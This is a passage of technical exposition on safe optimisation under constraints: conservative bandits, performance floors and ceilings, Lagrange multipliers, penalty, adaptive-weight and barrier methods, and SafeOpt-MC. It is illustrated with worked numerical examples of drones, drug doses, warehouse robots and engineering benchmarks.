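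The learner builds up a surplus by using the default and draws on it to try new options. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round on average and α = 0.1, so the requirement grows by 0.45 per round. Each round with the default then adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untested option might earn nothing, which would take away 0.45, so the learner has to use the default nine times before it can try something new. If the new option turns out to earn 0.6, each further use adds 0.15, and if it earns 0.4, each use takes away 0.05.

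Conservative UCB, an algorithm by Wu and colleagues, starts each round by picking the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. Before using that option, it calculates the lowest value the budget could plausibly have afterwards, and uses the default instead if that value is negative. If the confidence intervals hold, the total never drops below the requirement.

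This caution has a price, which they measure as regret, the reward lost in total compared with always using the best option. For K alternatives and n rounds, the worst-case regret of Conservative UCB is of the order of

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀),

where L grows only slowly with n. An ordinary algorithm pays the first term too, so the second is the price of the requirement. Halving α doubles it. They also analysed a simpler plan, in which the learner uses the default until it has saved enough to explore freely for the rest of the run. In the worst case, that plan multiplies the main term by about 1/(αμ₀), a factor of 20 in the example above. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the requirement applies only at the end of the run. In simulations with five options and α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually performed almost as well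 as the ordinary algorithm.

Later work also considers a stricter version in which every round must earn at least (1 − α) times the default's reward. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses this form, and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) points out that it does not allow free exploration. In the example, no surplus from earlier rounds would let the learner use an option that earns 0.4. This rule is close to SafeOpt's, with h equal to (1 − α) times the default's reward.

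A minimum performance level can apply to the total reward or to each round separately. A minimum on the total is appropriate only when good rounds can make up for bad ones, as they can for a company's revenue. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) names investment and health care as suitable uses, but a good result for one patient doesn't compensate another for an injury. Even a minimum on each round protects patients only if the reward measures the harm. If it measures only symptom relief, a treatment that relieves the symptom but damages the liver can still meet the minimum.

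The same question comes up when a system learns from people's preferences. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, study a system that shows a user two items, such as two answers from a language model, and learns only which one the user prefers. They want it to serve the user nearly as well as an existing, trusted system would. Since comparisons reveal only differences in quality, they score each item by its probability of beating the best one available. They require that the scores of the better item in each pair, added up over all rounds so far, reach at least a fraction 1 − α of the trusted system's total over the same rounds.

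When the budget runs out, the system would learn nothing from showing the trusted answer twice, because the user's choice would be random. The algorithm for the simplest case therefore pairs the trusted answer with a different, informative one. This meets the requirement no matter how bad the other answer is. In experiments on artificial data, the algorithms met the requirement in every round, while versions without the requirement violated it early on in nearly all settings. The rule is sensible if a bad answer can at worst waste the user's time. But showing dangerous medical advice next to a good answer would also meet the requirement.

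A minimum performance level and a separate limit can also apply together. In a further experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues had the drone fly a circle with a radius of one metre. They set the minimum performance level as an average tracking error of at most 0.2 metres, and kept the limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity. Every test met both conditions. When they raised the speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second, the tracking requirement, rather than the angular velocity limit, prevented them from going any faster.

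### When high values are the danger

In some tasks, high values are the dangerous ones. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) gives the example of a drug whose benefit and toxicity both rise with the dose, as with many drugs that kill cancer cells. Early trials of such drugs look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. Safety then requires an upper limit, f(a) ≤ h, whereas SafeOpt assumes a lower limit, f(a) ≥ h.

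A minimum performance level would favour unsafe doses of such a drug. It relies on unsafe settings performing worse than safe ones, but for any given patient, every unsafe dose outperforms every safe one. With a ceiling, the search for a higher score leads towards the safety limit, so the best safe dose has no safety margin, whereas under a floor the best setting has the largest margin. An optimiser with a ceiling therefore needs its most accurate safety estimates near the limit, where the most promising doses to test are.

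Losalka and Scarlett show that such problems can still be easier to search. They assume that increasing one variable, such as the dose, never lowers the function, and that its lowest value is safe for everyone. For each type of patient, the safe doses then form an unbroken range starting at zero, so the search can reach all of them if the function is continuous. Their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds for each type of patient the highest dose at which the upper end of the confidence interval equals the ceiling. It then tests the most uncertain of these doses. Testing at the edge of the safe range expands it, so the algorithm doesn't need to look for expanders.

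They tried this on a simulated trial in which toxicity depends on the dose and the patient's age:

toxicity = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × dose × age)),

with the dose between 0 and 1, age rescaled to run from 0 to 2, and a ceiling of 0.9. Toxicity reaches the ceiling when dose × age is about 0.44. The maximum tolerated dose is therefore 0.44 for a patient of age 1 on this scale and 0.22 for one of age 2. A dose of 0.4 gives a toxicity of 0.88 for the younger patient, just within the ceiling, and 0.98 for the older one. M-SafeUCB found the boundary almost exactly without testing an unsafe dose. A version of SafeOpt adapted to a ceiling also stayed safe and found the boundary about as well, but took much longer to compute. All of this was in simulation, with a toxicity curve that fitted the assumption.

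Losalka and Scarlett give a drone that may crash as an example of a task that needs a performance floor, because unsafe parameters also score low. That was true in the first quadrotor experiment. In the second, the drone crashed while the optimiser was searching for better tracking, so high scores were the dangerous ones under that objective. Whether a machine needs a floor or a ceiling can therefore depend on how the engineer scores its performance.

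The distinction between a ceiling and a floor matters much less once safety has its own function. A ceiling h on the toxicity of dose a becomes the constraint g(a) = h − toxicity(a) ≥ 0, and a floor on any other quantity takes the same form with the sign reversed. The drug's benefit can then be a separate objective f, which need not rise with the dose. Losalka and Scarlett suggest first using g alone to find the boundary of the safe doses, then searching within it for the best value of f. If the benefit levels off or falls at high doses, the best dose may be well below the maximum tolerated one.

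## Why do performance and safety so often conflict?

Performance and safety conflict between two settings if the one with the higher score f has the smaller margin g. In the running example, where f(a) = 10a − a² and g(a) = 3 − a, this is true of any two settings between 0 and 5, because f rises over that range while g falls. Above 5 both fall, so lowering the setting from 7 to 5 raises both.

### One setting drives both quantities

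Take a controller that corrects a position error at regular steps. At each step it measures the error and removes a fraction K of the measured value. With a perfect sensor, a fraction 1 − K of the error would remain after each step. A real sensor adds noise, and the controller "corrects" the noise too, which pushes the machine away from its target. Once the original error has died away, the noise keeps the machine jittering with a standard deviation of

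√(K / (2 − K)) × the standard deviation of the sensor noise,

if the noise at each step is independent of the rest. With K = 0.2, the controller needs 11 steps to remove 90% of an error, and the jitter is a third of the sensor noise. With K = 0.5 it needs 4 steps, and the jitter is 58% of the noise. With K = 0.8 it needs only 2, but the jitter rises to 82%. The engineer can't have the quick response without the jitter because the same number sets both. Short time constants had this double effect on the quadrotor that crashed.

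Many of the cancer drugs that Losalka and Scarlett discuss poison dividing cells. Healthy tissue such as bone marrow also contains dividing cells, so the same action that attacks the cancer also harms the patient.

Losalka and Scarlett also mention a robot's speed in doing its task, which they treat as a measure of caution. Suppose a warehouse robot detects obstacles 3 metres ahead, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of v it needs v/2 + v²/4 metres to stop. That is 0.75 metres at 1 metre per second, 2 metres at 2 metres per second, and 3.75 metres at 3 metres per second, which is too far. Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 metres per second doubles the robot's deliveries per hour but cuts the spare distance from 2.25 metres to 1. The highest safe speed is about 2.6 metres per second, which is also the best safe speed because deliveries always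 increase with speed.

### The objective leaves out a harm

An optimiser that compares settings only by their score f will choose a setting with a slightly higher score, however much uncounted damage it does. Suppose a machine has a second parameter b, from 0 to 100, which adds 0.01b to the score and heats the motor. Raising b from 0 to 100 adds only one point, and the best score is about 25. An optimiser that receives only the score will still settle on b = 100, because it lacks the information, such as a smell of burning, that would make an engineer turn b down at once.

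Leaving a harm out of the score doesn't always cause a conflict. If b had no effect on the score, all its values would score equally well, and if heat happened to slow the machine down, the search for a better score would also keep the motor cool. A conflict arises when the machine can score higher by using up its safety margin. This is common because margins require material, time or energy, which engineers usually use optimisers to save.

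*Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (Tian, Zuniga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aeroplane wing that should be as light as possible. Removing material makes the wing lighter but also weaker. An optimiser that minimises weight will therefore keep removing material until the wing starts to break, and the best design is the last one before that point.

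### A stronger search reaches more extreme settings

Tian and colleagues also give the example of a motor that has to move a platform to a given position. An optimiser set to increase speed might keep raising the voltage until the motor burns out.

How far the optimiser goes matters because side effects often grow faster than benefits. Suppose that the platform's speed is proportional to the motor's voltage and heat is proportional to the voltage squared, so that the motor produces 1 unit of heat at 10 volts, 4 at 20 volts and 9 at 30 volts. Suppose also that the motor can get rid of 5 units. Someone who tunes it by hand from 10 volts to 20 doubles the speed and never notices the heat. An optimiser that searches up to 30 volts increases the speed by another 50% but destroys the motor. The objective left out heat in both cases, but this did no harm until the motor produced more heat than it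 could get rid of.

### Tuning uses up the improvements that help both

An engineer who finds a change that makes a machine both faster and safer will usually make it straight away, so after enough tuning only trade-offs remain. Roughly speaking, a setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting is better on every measure. In the running example, a = 7 is not Pareto optimal, because a = 5 scores higher and is closer to the safe range. At a = 4, the engineer can raise the score or improve the margin, but not both. Stenger and colleagues name two typical trade-offs in control engineering, one between tracking accurately and saving energy, and the other between responding quickly and not overshooting the target.

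The trade-offs an engineer faces depend on what she is allowed to change. If she can set only the warehouse robot's speed, she has to trade speed against safety. If she can also fit brakes twice as strong, the robot's highest safe speed rises from 2.6 to 3.3 metres per second, and at the old speed it would stop with distance to spare. She can therefore improve both speed and safety, at least until better brakes are unavailable or too expensive.

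### The condition for the best safe setting

The running example has one parameter and one limit, and we can use calculus to show where its best safe setting, a*, must lie. Suppose that f and g are smooth. If g(a*) is above zero, the limit is slack, and the engineer can move a little in either direction without breaking it. Neither move can improve f, since a* is the best safe setting, so the slope f′(a*) must be zero.

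But f′(a) = 10 − 2a is zero only at a = 5, which is unsafe, so the limit can't be slack at the best safe setting, a*. Nor can a* be at the bottom of the range, because f is rising there. It must therefore lie on the limit, where g(a*) = 0. A limit is called active when g is zero at the best safe setting.

At a*, f must still be rising in the direction that breaks the limit, since otherwise the engineer could do better by stepping back. The slopes of f and g therefore have opposite signs, and there is a number λ ≥ 0 with

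f′(a*) + λg′(a*) = 0.

This number is the multiplier. In the running example f′(3) = 4 and g′(3) = −1, so λ = 4.

The multiplier is the rate at which the best attainable score rises as the engineer loosens the limit. If she allows g to fall to −ε instead of zero, the setting can move by about ε/|g′|, which raises the score by about f′ε/|g′|, or λε. Moving the limit from 3 to 3.1 should therefore gain about 0.4. The best score rises by 0.39, from 21 to 21.39, because the slope of f falls along the way. The multiplier drops to 2 when the limit is at 4 and to zero when it reaches 5. Moving the limit from 3 to 5 gains 4 points in total.

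Engineers can also use the multiplier to value safety equipment. For the warehouse robot, f is its speed and g is its spare stopping distance. The multiplier is about 0.55 at the best safe speed, so a sensor that detects obstacles one metre further ahead would let the robot go roughly half a metre per second faster. The multiplier depends on the units, so an engineer can't directly compare the multipliers of a distance limit and a temperature limit.

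With several parameters and q limits, the condition becomes

∇f + λ₁∇g₁ + … + λ_q∇g_q = 0,

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes in all the parameters, no multiplier is negative, and every slack limit has a multiplier of zero. A limit is binding if its multiplier is positive. If a small change to the setting raises f, then the other terms must add up to something negative, so the change also reduces the margin of at least one binding limit. Performance and safety therefore always conflict around a best setting held back by a binding limit, whatever the physics of the machine.

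The derivation requires g to have a nonzero slope where it crosses zero. An engineer could write the limit a ≤ 3 as g(a) = (3 − a)³, which allows exactly the same settings but has a slope of zero at a = 3. No value of λ then satisfies the condition, even though the best safe setting is still a = 3.

Under the coupled definition, g(a) = f(a) − h, and the condition becomes (1 + λ)f′(a*) = 0. Since λ can't be negative, f′(a*) must be zero, just as it would be without a limit. A minimum performance level therefore never lowers the best score.

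### When the limit costs nothing

If the limit stays at a ≤ 3 but the objective becomes f(a) = 4a − a², the peak is at a = 2, where f = 4 and the margin is g(2) = 1. The limit is slack and λ = 0, so loosening it would not improve performance, and the engineer could tighten it to a ≤ 2 without reducing performance. Performance and safety do not conflict between a = 2 and a = 3, because lowering a improves both.

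With f(a) = 6a − a², the peak is at exactly a = 3. The limit is active, but its multiplier is zero because the engineer would choose a = 3 even without the limit. An active limit therefore doesn't always mean a conflict.

When an objective has more than one peak, removing a limit that is not active can change the best solution. Suppose an objective has a peak of 8 at a = 2 and a higher peak of 12 at a = 9, while safety requires a ≤ 5 and every other safe setting scores below 8. The best safe setting is a = 2, so the limit is slack and its multiplier is zero. Loosening the limit slightly gains nothing, but removing it gains 4 points. The multiplier can miss a large conflict like this because it measures only the value of small changes. *Probability Distribution-free General Scenario Programming* (2021) gives the usual rule that removing inactive limits leaves the best solution unchanged, which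 holds for the single-peaked examples above but not here. The argument that the best safe setting must lie on the limit also fails here, because it applies only when the objective has no peak in the safe range.

Whether a setting is dangerous can also depend on the task. When Berkenkamp and colleagues had their drone fly in a circle at 1 metre per second, the best controller used a short time constant, an aggressive setting that was safe at that speed. At higher speeds, the drone reached the limits of its actuators and lagged behind the point it was meant to follow. Similarly aggressive settings became unsafe, and the best time constants were longer.

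### How often do limits bind?

Published cases over-represent conflict between performance and safety. A limit that never binds doesn't cause an accident, and an engineer may never think to write it down. Researchers who want to show that a safe optimiser works also need a problem in which the safety constraint restricts performance. Examples like the ones above therefore can't show that conflict is common.

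Tian and colleagues counted the active limits in nine engineering design problems from earlier research. Where the best design was unknown, they approximated it with a search that used millions of evaluations.

| Problem | Variables | Limits | Active at the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bar truss | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Spring | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Welded beam | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gas pipeline compressor | 4 | 1 | 1 |
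| Pressure vessel | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Speed reducer | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Planetary gear train | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Rolling bearing | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Cantilever beam | 30 | 21 | 1 |

Every problem has at least one active limit, but only 14 of the 66 limits, about a fifth, are active. An engineer with many limits should therefore expect at least one to restrict performance, although any particular one probably won't.

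The truss shows how much an active limit can worsen performance. The aim is to use as little material as possible without exceeding a maximum stress. Thickening all three bars by the same factor divides the stresses by that factor, so loosening the stress limit by 1% allows a truss with about 1% less material.

The results from these nine problems may not generalise. Tian and colleagues say the problems cover most of the mechanical design problems of this type in a larger test collection. Researchers build such collections to test methods for handling limits, so they have little reason to include problems in which the limits make no difference. Some of the limits are also not about safety, such as the pressure vessel's minimum volume and maximum length. Finally, the count shows only which limits are active, not their multipliers.

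Tian and colleagues restrict their claim to physical limits that the designer doesn't know in advance. They accept that when people choose the limits, the best design may lie well inside them. That makes sense, since a cautious rule may forbid only settings nobody would want. But a limit someone chose can still matter, as the drone's limit on angular velocity did.

Other test problems show how much the answer depends on the designer's choices. *GNBG-C* (Ghasemzadeh, Babakhani and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates artificial optimisation problems. The program starts from an objective whose best point is known and adds limits around that point. The user decides whether the point lies strictly inside all the limits or exactly on one or more of them, so counting the active limits would only show what the user chose. In either case, the point is the best with or without the limits,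 as in the example with f(a) = 6a − a², so the limits never reduce performance.

*On the Convergence of Interior-Point Methods for Bound-Constrained Nonlinear Optimization Problems* (2024) distinguishes limits that are merely active from those that bind. In one of its test problems, with 1,000 variables, 300 are on a bound with a non-zero multiplier, 200 are on a bound with a zero multiplier, and the other 500 are not held by any bound. In another problem, all 100 variables are on binding bounds, and in a third, only one of three is. For an electrical power network, *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) reports an average of about 6 active limits out of 142.

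All these figures come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often limits bind on machines in use. The survey of hardware experiments by Stenger and colleagues is closer to practice, but it counts how researchers set up their problems. Of the 110 studies, 57 used the simplest form, with one objective, a search range fixed in advance and no separately measured limits. Those machines may still have had dangerous settings. The researchers may have kept the search range narrow enough to exclude them, or included the dangerous quantity in the cost. In the survey's tutorial example, a cart that balances a pole, the search covers only gains between −10 and −2.

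A safety limit is likely to bind when the objective rewards reducing something that also provides the safety margin, such as the weight of a wing, and the search range is wide enough to use up that margin. A limit added as a precaution is much less certain to bind. The evidence does not support the broader claim that performance and safety usually conflict.

### Conflict during the search

Even when the best setting is comfortably safe, the search for it can be dangerous. Take f(a) = 4a − a² again, with its safe peak at a = 2, and let an ordinary Bayesian optimiser choose among whole-number settings. Suppose the engineer assumed beforehand that f is about 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 5, and that the correlation between settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/8), as in the earlier example. The first test, at a = 1, gives exactly f = 3. With intervals of two standard deviations,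 the upper ends are now:

| Setting a | True f(a) | Upper end of the interval for f | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7.35 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 9.77 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 10.43 | no |
| 5 | −5 | 10.31 | no |

An optimiser that tests the setting with the highest upper end chooses a = 4, which is unsafe and scores worse than the setting it started from. It tests a = 4 only because the data so far don't rule out a high score there.

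The opposite can happen too. In the original example, an engineer who knows the limit in advance never has to run an unsafe test, but the limit still lowers the performance she can reach by 4 points.

The two kinds of conflict call for different remedies. When the best setting is on a binding limit, better knowledge of f and g won't raise the best safe score, so the engineer has to loosen the limit or change the machine. When the danger is that tests during the search will break the limit, she does need better knowledge of f and g, which she can get from a simulation, a better model or cautious tests. The multiplier helps only with the first kind of conflict. In the last example it is zero, although the optimiser's second test would have broken the limit.

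## Why not subtract a safety penalty from the objective?

An engineer who measures safety separately doesn't have to impose it as a limit. She can take points off the score of any setting that breaks the limit, and let the optimiser maximise what is left:

f(a) − w × violation(a), where violation(a) = max(0, −g(a)).

The violation is the amount by which a setting breaks the safety limit, and it is zero if the setting is safe. The weight w is the number of points subtracted for each unit of violation.

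A penalty is attractive because she again has only one number to maximise. According to *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), fixed weights are so common in machine learning because they work with standard optimisers, require almost no knowledge of the problem's structure, and add very little computation. A penalty also grows with the size of the violation, so a test slightly over the limit loses much less than one far over it, whereas a constraint rules out both.

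### The running example with a penalty

In the running example, f(a) = 10a − a² and the limit is a ≤ 3, so any a above 3 violates the limit by a − 3. Above the limit, the penalised score has a slope of 10 − 2a − w, so it peaks at a = 5 − w/2. This peak moves down as w increases, until it reaches 3.

| Weight w | Best setting | f | Violation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
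| 1 | 4.5 | 24.75 | 1.5 | 23.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 22 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 22.75 | 0.5 | 21.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 10 | 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

With w = 2, moving from a = 3 to a = 4 raises performance by 3 points and the penalty by only 2, so the optimiser chooses the unsafe setting. When w is 4 (the multiplier in this example) or more, a step past the limit raises the penalty by at least as much as it raises performance.

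Now suppose the engineer fits a better motor and the objective becomes 12a − a². With w = 4, the penalised score is 27 at a = 3 and 32 − 4 = 28 at a = 4. The score is now highest at a = 4, beyond the limit, although the danger has not changed. The constraint a ≤ 3 still keeps the machine at 3, while the penalty would need a weight of 6 to do the same. A fixed weight sets how much extra performance makes up for a given violation, so a large enough gain in performance can always outweigh the penalty.

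### Finding the weight

Many engineers use an even simpler formula, the weighted sum f(a) + w × g(a), which also rewards margin beyond what the limit requires. In the original example, its peak is at a = 5 − w/2 for any weight up to 10. A weight of 4 gives a = 3, but a weight of 6 gives a = 2, where f is only 16. The weight therefore has to be exactly right, whereas a penalty on violations alone only has to be large enough, at least in theory.

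The right weight is the multiplier at the best safe setting, which the engineer doesn't know until she has solved the problem. The weight also depends on the units, so she has to divide it by 100 if she measures violations in centimetres instead of metres. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports that in a simulated task with holes to avoid, a smaller recorded violation for a hole required a larger weight to get similar results.

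In practice she finds the weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven complete training runs to find a weight that removed about half of a neural network's parameters, as their limit required. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave at most 54%, the six largest gave 75% or more, and none landed on the target. (A finer search might have found one that did, as they acknowledge.)

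A penalty weight that works on one task may fail on another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search, for each of five simulated tasks, for the largest weight that kept performance above 75% of its level without a penalty. That weight was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a weight hides the requirement. Anyone can check whether a machine stays below 0.5 radians per second, and if an engineer raises that limit to 0.6, others can see that she has relaxed the requirement. Lowering a weight from 4 to 3 also relaxes it, but looks like routine tuning.

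### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

For some problems no weight is right. Suppose a robot has three speeds:

| Speed | Performance f | Safety margin g | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4w |
| Medium | 6 | 1 | 6 + w |
| Fast | 10 | −2 | 10 − 2w |

Medium is the best safe choice, but an optimiser using the weighted sum never chooses it, whatever the value of w. Fast scores highest when w is below 1, and slow does when w is above 1. At w = 1, fast and slow tie at 8, while medium scores 7. On a graph of performance against margin, medium lies below the straight line from slow to fast, so the frontier of best trade-offs bends inwards there. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) notes that weighted sums can miss inward-bending stretches whatever the weights.

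The same thing happens with smooth functions. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted value is x = π/6. With any weight below 1, the weighted sum leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and with any weight above 1 it leads to x = 0, the worst value for the objective.

A penalty that applies only to violations avoids this problem. Slow and medium keep their scores of 4 and 6, and fast drops to 10 − 2w, so medium scores highest for any weight above 2. Ramirez and colleagues therefore exempt such penalties from their criticism.

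### A penalty gives no warning

Penalising only violations gives no warning before the first violation, which is a problem when every test has to be safe. The penalty is zero at all safe settings, so the penalised scores there are the same as the ordinary ones. In the running example, tests at a = 1, 2 and 3 return 9, 16 and 21 whatever the penalty weight. Because these scores are rising, an optimiser that models only the score is likely to try a = 4 next and detect the limit only by breaking it. The separate measurement g falls from 2 to 1 to 0 over the same tests, which gives clear warning of the limit.

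A very large weight doesn't help with this, and it can spoil the model, because it makes the score drop sharply at the limit and a Gaussian process smooths out that drop. Suppose the engineer gives every crash a score of −100, and the model starts from a prediction of 0 and uses the same correlation as earlier, exp(−d²/8). A crash at a = 4 would by itself lead the model to predict about −88 at a = 3, the best safe setting. Stenger and colleagues warn that keeping the score smooth across the border between crashed and successful tests may take considerable expert knowledge.

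*Mixed-Variable Bayesian Optimization* (2019) compares penalties of 500, 250 and 125 points in three existing optimisers. Results improved slightly as the penalty shrank, presumably because a smaller penalty steers the search away from a smaller region. Even with the smallest penalty, all three did worse than random search, and a much smaller one would have made them more likely to break the constraints.

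In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) taught a four-legged robot to jump using an objective with no safety penalty. A failed jump gave them no usable measurement, so they recorded only that it had failed and used this to update a separate model of the constraint. They trained the performance model only on successful jumps. The robot jumped significantly higher than it had with manual tuning. It sometimes failed during learning, which they accepted because a fall was undesirable but not catastrophic.

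### Exact penalties

A penalty is exact if some finite weight makes the best safe setting a peak of the penalised score. Dolgopolik (2018) shows in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* that the smallest such weight is the rate at which the objective improves just outside the limit, divided by the rate at which the violation grows. In the running example, this is 4/1 = 4. The engineer doesn't need to use exactly 4, because any larger weight also works.

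If she squares the violation, the penalty has zero slope at the limit, so a small step past it adds almost no penalty. The best setting is then a = 3 + 2/(1 + w), which is 3.4 for w = 4 and 3.01 for w = 199, but never exactly 3. Dolgopolik shows that smooth penalties in general have this defect.

His condition is also local, since it compares the best safe setting only with its neighbours. The earlier example has a peak of 8 at a = 2, a peak of 12 at a = 9 and the limit a ≤ 5. The multiplier is zero, so the safe peak is a local peak even without a penalty. But the violation at a = 9 is 4, and the penalised score there, 12 − 4w, stays above 8 until w reaches 1. The engineer therefore has to know something about performance far outside the safe region to choose a large enough weight.

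*No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (2023) derives a sufficient weight from confidence intervals. Suppose that, according to the model, one setting scores at most 26 and breaks the limit by at least 1, while another is certainly safe and scores at least 20. A weight of 6 is then enough to rule out the unsafe setting. However, if a setting might be safe according to the model, its smallest possible violation is zero and no weight rules it out. *A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (2025) describes another option, which is to raise the weight as the search goes on, but an engineer who waits for violations before raising it has already run the unsafe tests.

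An exact penalty gives the right final answer if its weight is large enough, but the tests run before reaching that answer can still be unsafe.

### Weights that adapt during the search

Instead of guessing the weight, the optimiser can adjust it after each test, raising it when the test breaks the limit and lowering it when there is margin to spare. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, do this with Gaussian process models of both functions. At each round their algorithm tests the setting with the highest estimated f(a) + w × g(a), then updates the weight:

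new w = old w − step size × g(a),

where g(a) is the estimated margin. It keeps w between zero and a cap. If the optimiser knew f and g exactly in the running example, the search would go as follows:

| Test | Weight (step size 1) | Setting | Weight (step size 3) | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 4.5 | 2.75 |
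| 5 | 3.75 | 3.125 | 3.75 | 3.125 |

Both searches approach w = 4 and a = 3 without anyone supplying the multiplier. With the objective 12a − a², the weight would move towards 6 and the setting would still approach 3. But with a step size of 1, every test in the table breaks the limit, and with a step size of 3, the search swings from one side of the limit to the other. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports this kind of overshoot in the training of AI agents.

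Zhou and Ji intend their method for limits on a total. They add up g over all rounds, so a safe test can make up for an unsafe one. With the three robot speeds, the weight would hover around 1 and the robot would run fast about twice for every slow run. The average margin is then zero and the average score is 8, better than medium's 6, but two tests in three are unsafe. Fixing the weight at its ideal value of 1 wouldn't help, because slow and fast tie at that weight. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this point about systems that take a series of decisions, where solutions that break the limit can score as well as the right one even with the ideal weight.

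Damping the updates can make the weight settle. The undamped version doesn't converge on the cosine problem, but Ramirez and colleagues found that a damped version reached the best permitted point at every limit they tried.

Adaptive weights still require some assumptions. Zhou and Ji assume that some mix of settings keeps a positive margin on average, though the engineer doesn't need to know a safe setting to start from. The cap on the weight must also exceed the true multiplier. She can calculate a high enough cap from a known safe setting by taking the largest possible improvement over its performance and dividing that by its margin. For a = 1 in the running example, this gives (21 − 9)/2 = 6. She doesn't know the 21 in advance, so she has to use an upper bound.

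### Barriers

A barrier lowers the score before the machine reaches the limit. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the logarithm of the margin. For a score to be maximised, the formula is

f(a) + η × log g(a),

where η sets the strength of the barrier. As the margin shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit. In the running example, the best setting is about 2.78 with η = 1 and 2.98 with η = 0.1, so a weaker barrier costs less performance but leaves less margin.

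Even with this formula, one long step could jump over the barrier and make a test unsafe, so Usmanova and colleagues limit each step to at most half of the remaining margin. From a = 1, the search could go no further than 2, then 2.5, then 2.75. They prove that with high probability every test stays within the limits. Their method also handles many more parameters than Gaussian process methods usually can.

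The method requires the engineer to supply a safe starting point with some margin, and bounds on how steep the functions are and how quickly their slopes change. She also needs more measurements close to the limit, where noise matters most. If the problem has several peaks, the method is guaranteed only to reach a point that small steps can't improve, up to a chosen accuracy. In the worst case, doubling that accuracy multiplies the number of measurements by about 128. Like SafeOpt, the method can't cross a gap of unsafe settings. Because it uses the margin at every step, she still has to measure g separately.

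### When a penalty is the right tool

A penalty suits a limit that can be exceeded for a price. Suppose a in the running example is a factory's power use, and its supplier charges 2 points for each unit above 3. The penalty with w = 2 then equals that charge, and a = 4 is the right answer, because the factory gains 3 points and pays 2, leaving it 1 point better off than under a strict limit at 3.

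Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. Weighted sums are also useful before anyone has chosen a limit. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019), a study of ceramic components, recommends varying the weights to get a rough picture of the available trade-offs, though this can miss some of them.

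Other problems need a limit on the total amount of violation. Zhou and Ji give the example of a cloud computing service that is allowed to exceed its target response time on fewer than 5% of jobs. *VABO* (2021) lets the engineer choose how heavily to count violations of each size and set a budget for their total over the whole search. If the budget is unlimited, only the final answer has to respect the limits, and if it is zero, the problem closely resembles safe optimisation.

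## How does an optimiser respect safety limits that are separate from the objective?

SafeOpt-MC (short for "multiple constraints"), an algorithm that Berkenkamp and colleagues developed from SafeOpt, gives every safety limit its own function. Each test returns a noisy measurement of the objective f and of each of the q safety constraints, g₁ to g_q. The optimiser may test a setting only if it can certify, with high probability, that every g is at least zero there. The setting's score on f doesn't affect whether it counts as safe.

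A round of the search follows the same steps as in SafeOpt, but uses different functions at some of them:

| Step | SafeOpt | SafeOpt-MC |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers returned by each test | 1 | q + 1 |
| Condition for a safe setting | f(a) ≥ h | g_i(a) ≥ 0 for every i |
| Intervals that decide the potential maximisers | f | f |
| Intervals that decide the expanders | f | the constraints |
| Next test | widest interval for f | widest interval for any function |

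If the only constraint is g(a) = f(a) − h, the two algorithms are the same. Berkenkamp and colleagues used only this constraint in their first drone experiment.

### Joining the functions with an index

Sui and colleagues proved their guarantee for one unknown function. To reuse the proof, Berkenkamp and colleagues combine f and all the constraints into a single function r with an extra input, the index i:

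r(a, 0) = f(a), and r(a, i) = g_i(a) for i = 1, …, q.

In the running example, the score at a = 1 is r(1, 0) = 9 and the safety margin there is r(1, 1) = 2. A Gaussian process can treat the index as another input, so the earlier formulas for the mean and standard deviation still apply. After n tests, the model contains n(q + 1) measurements.

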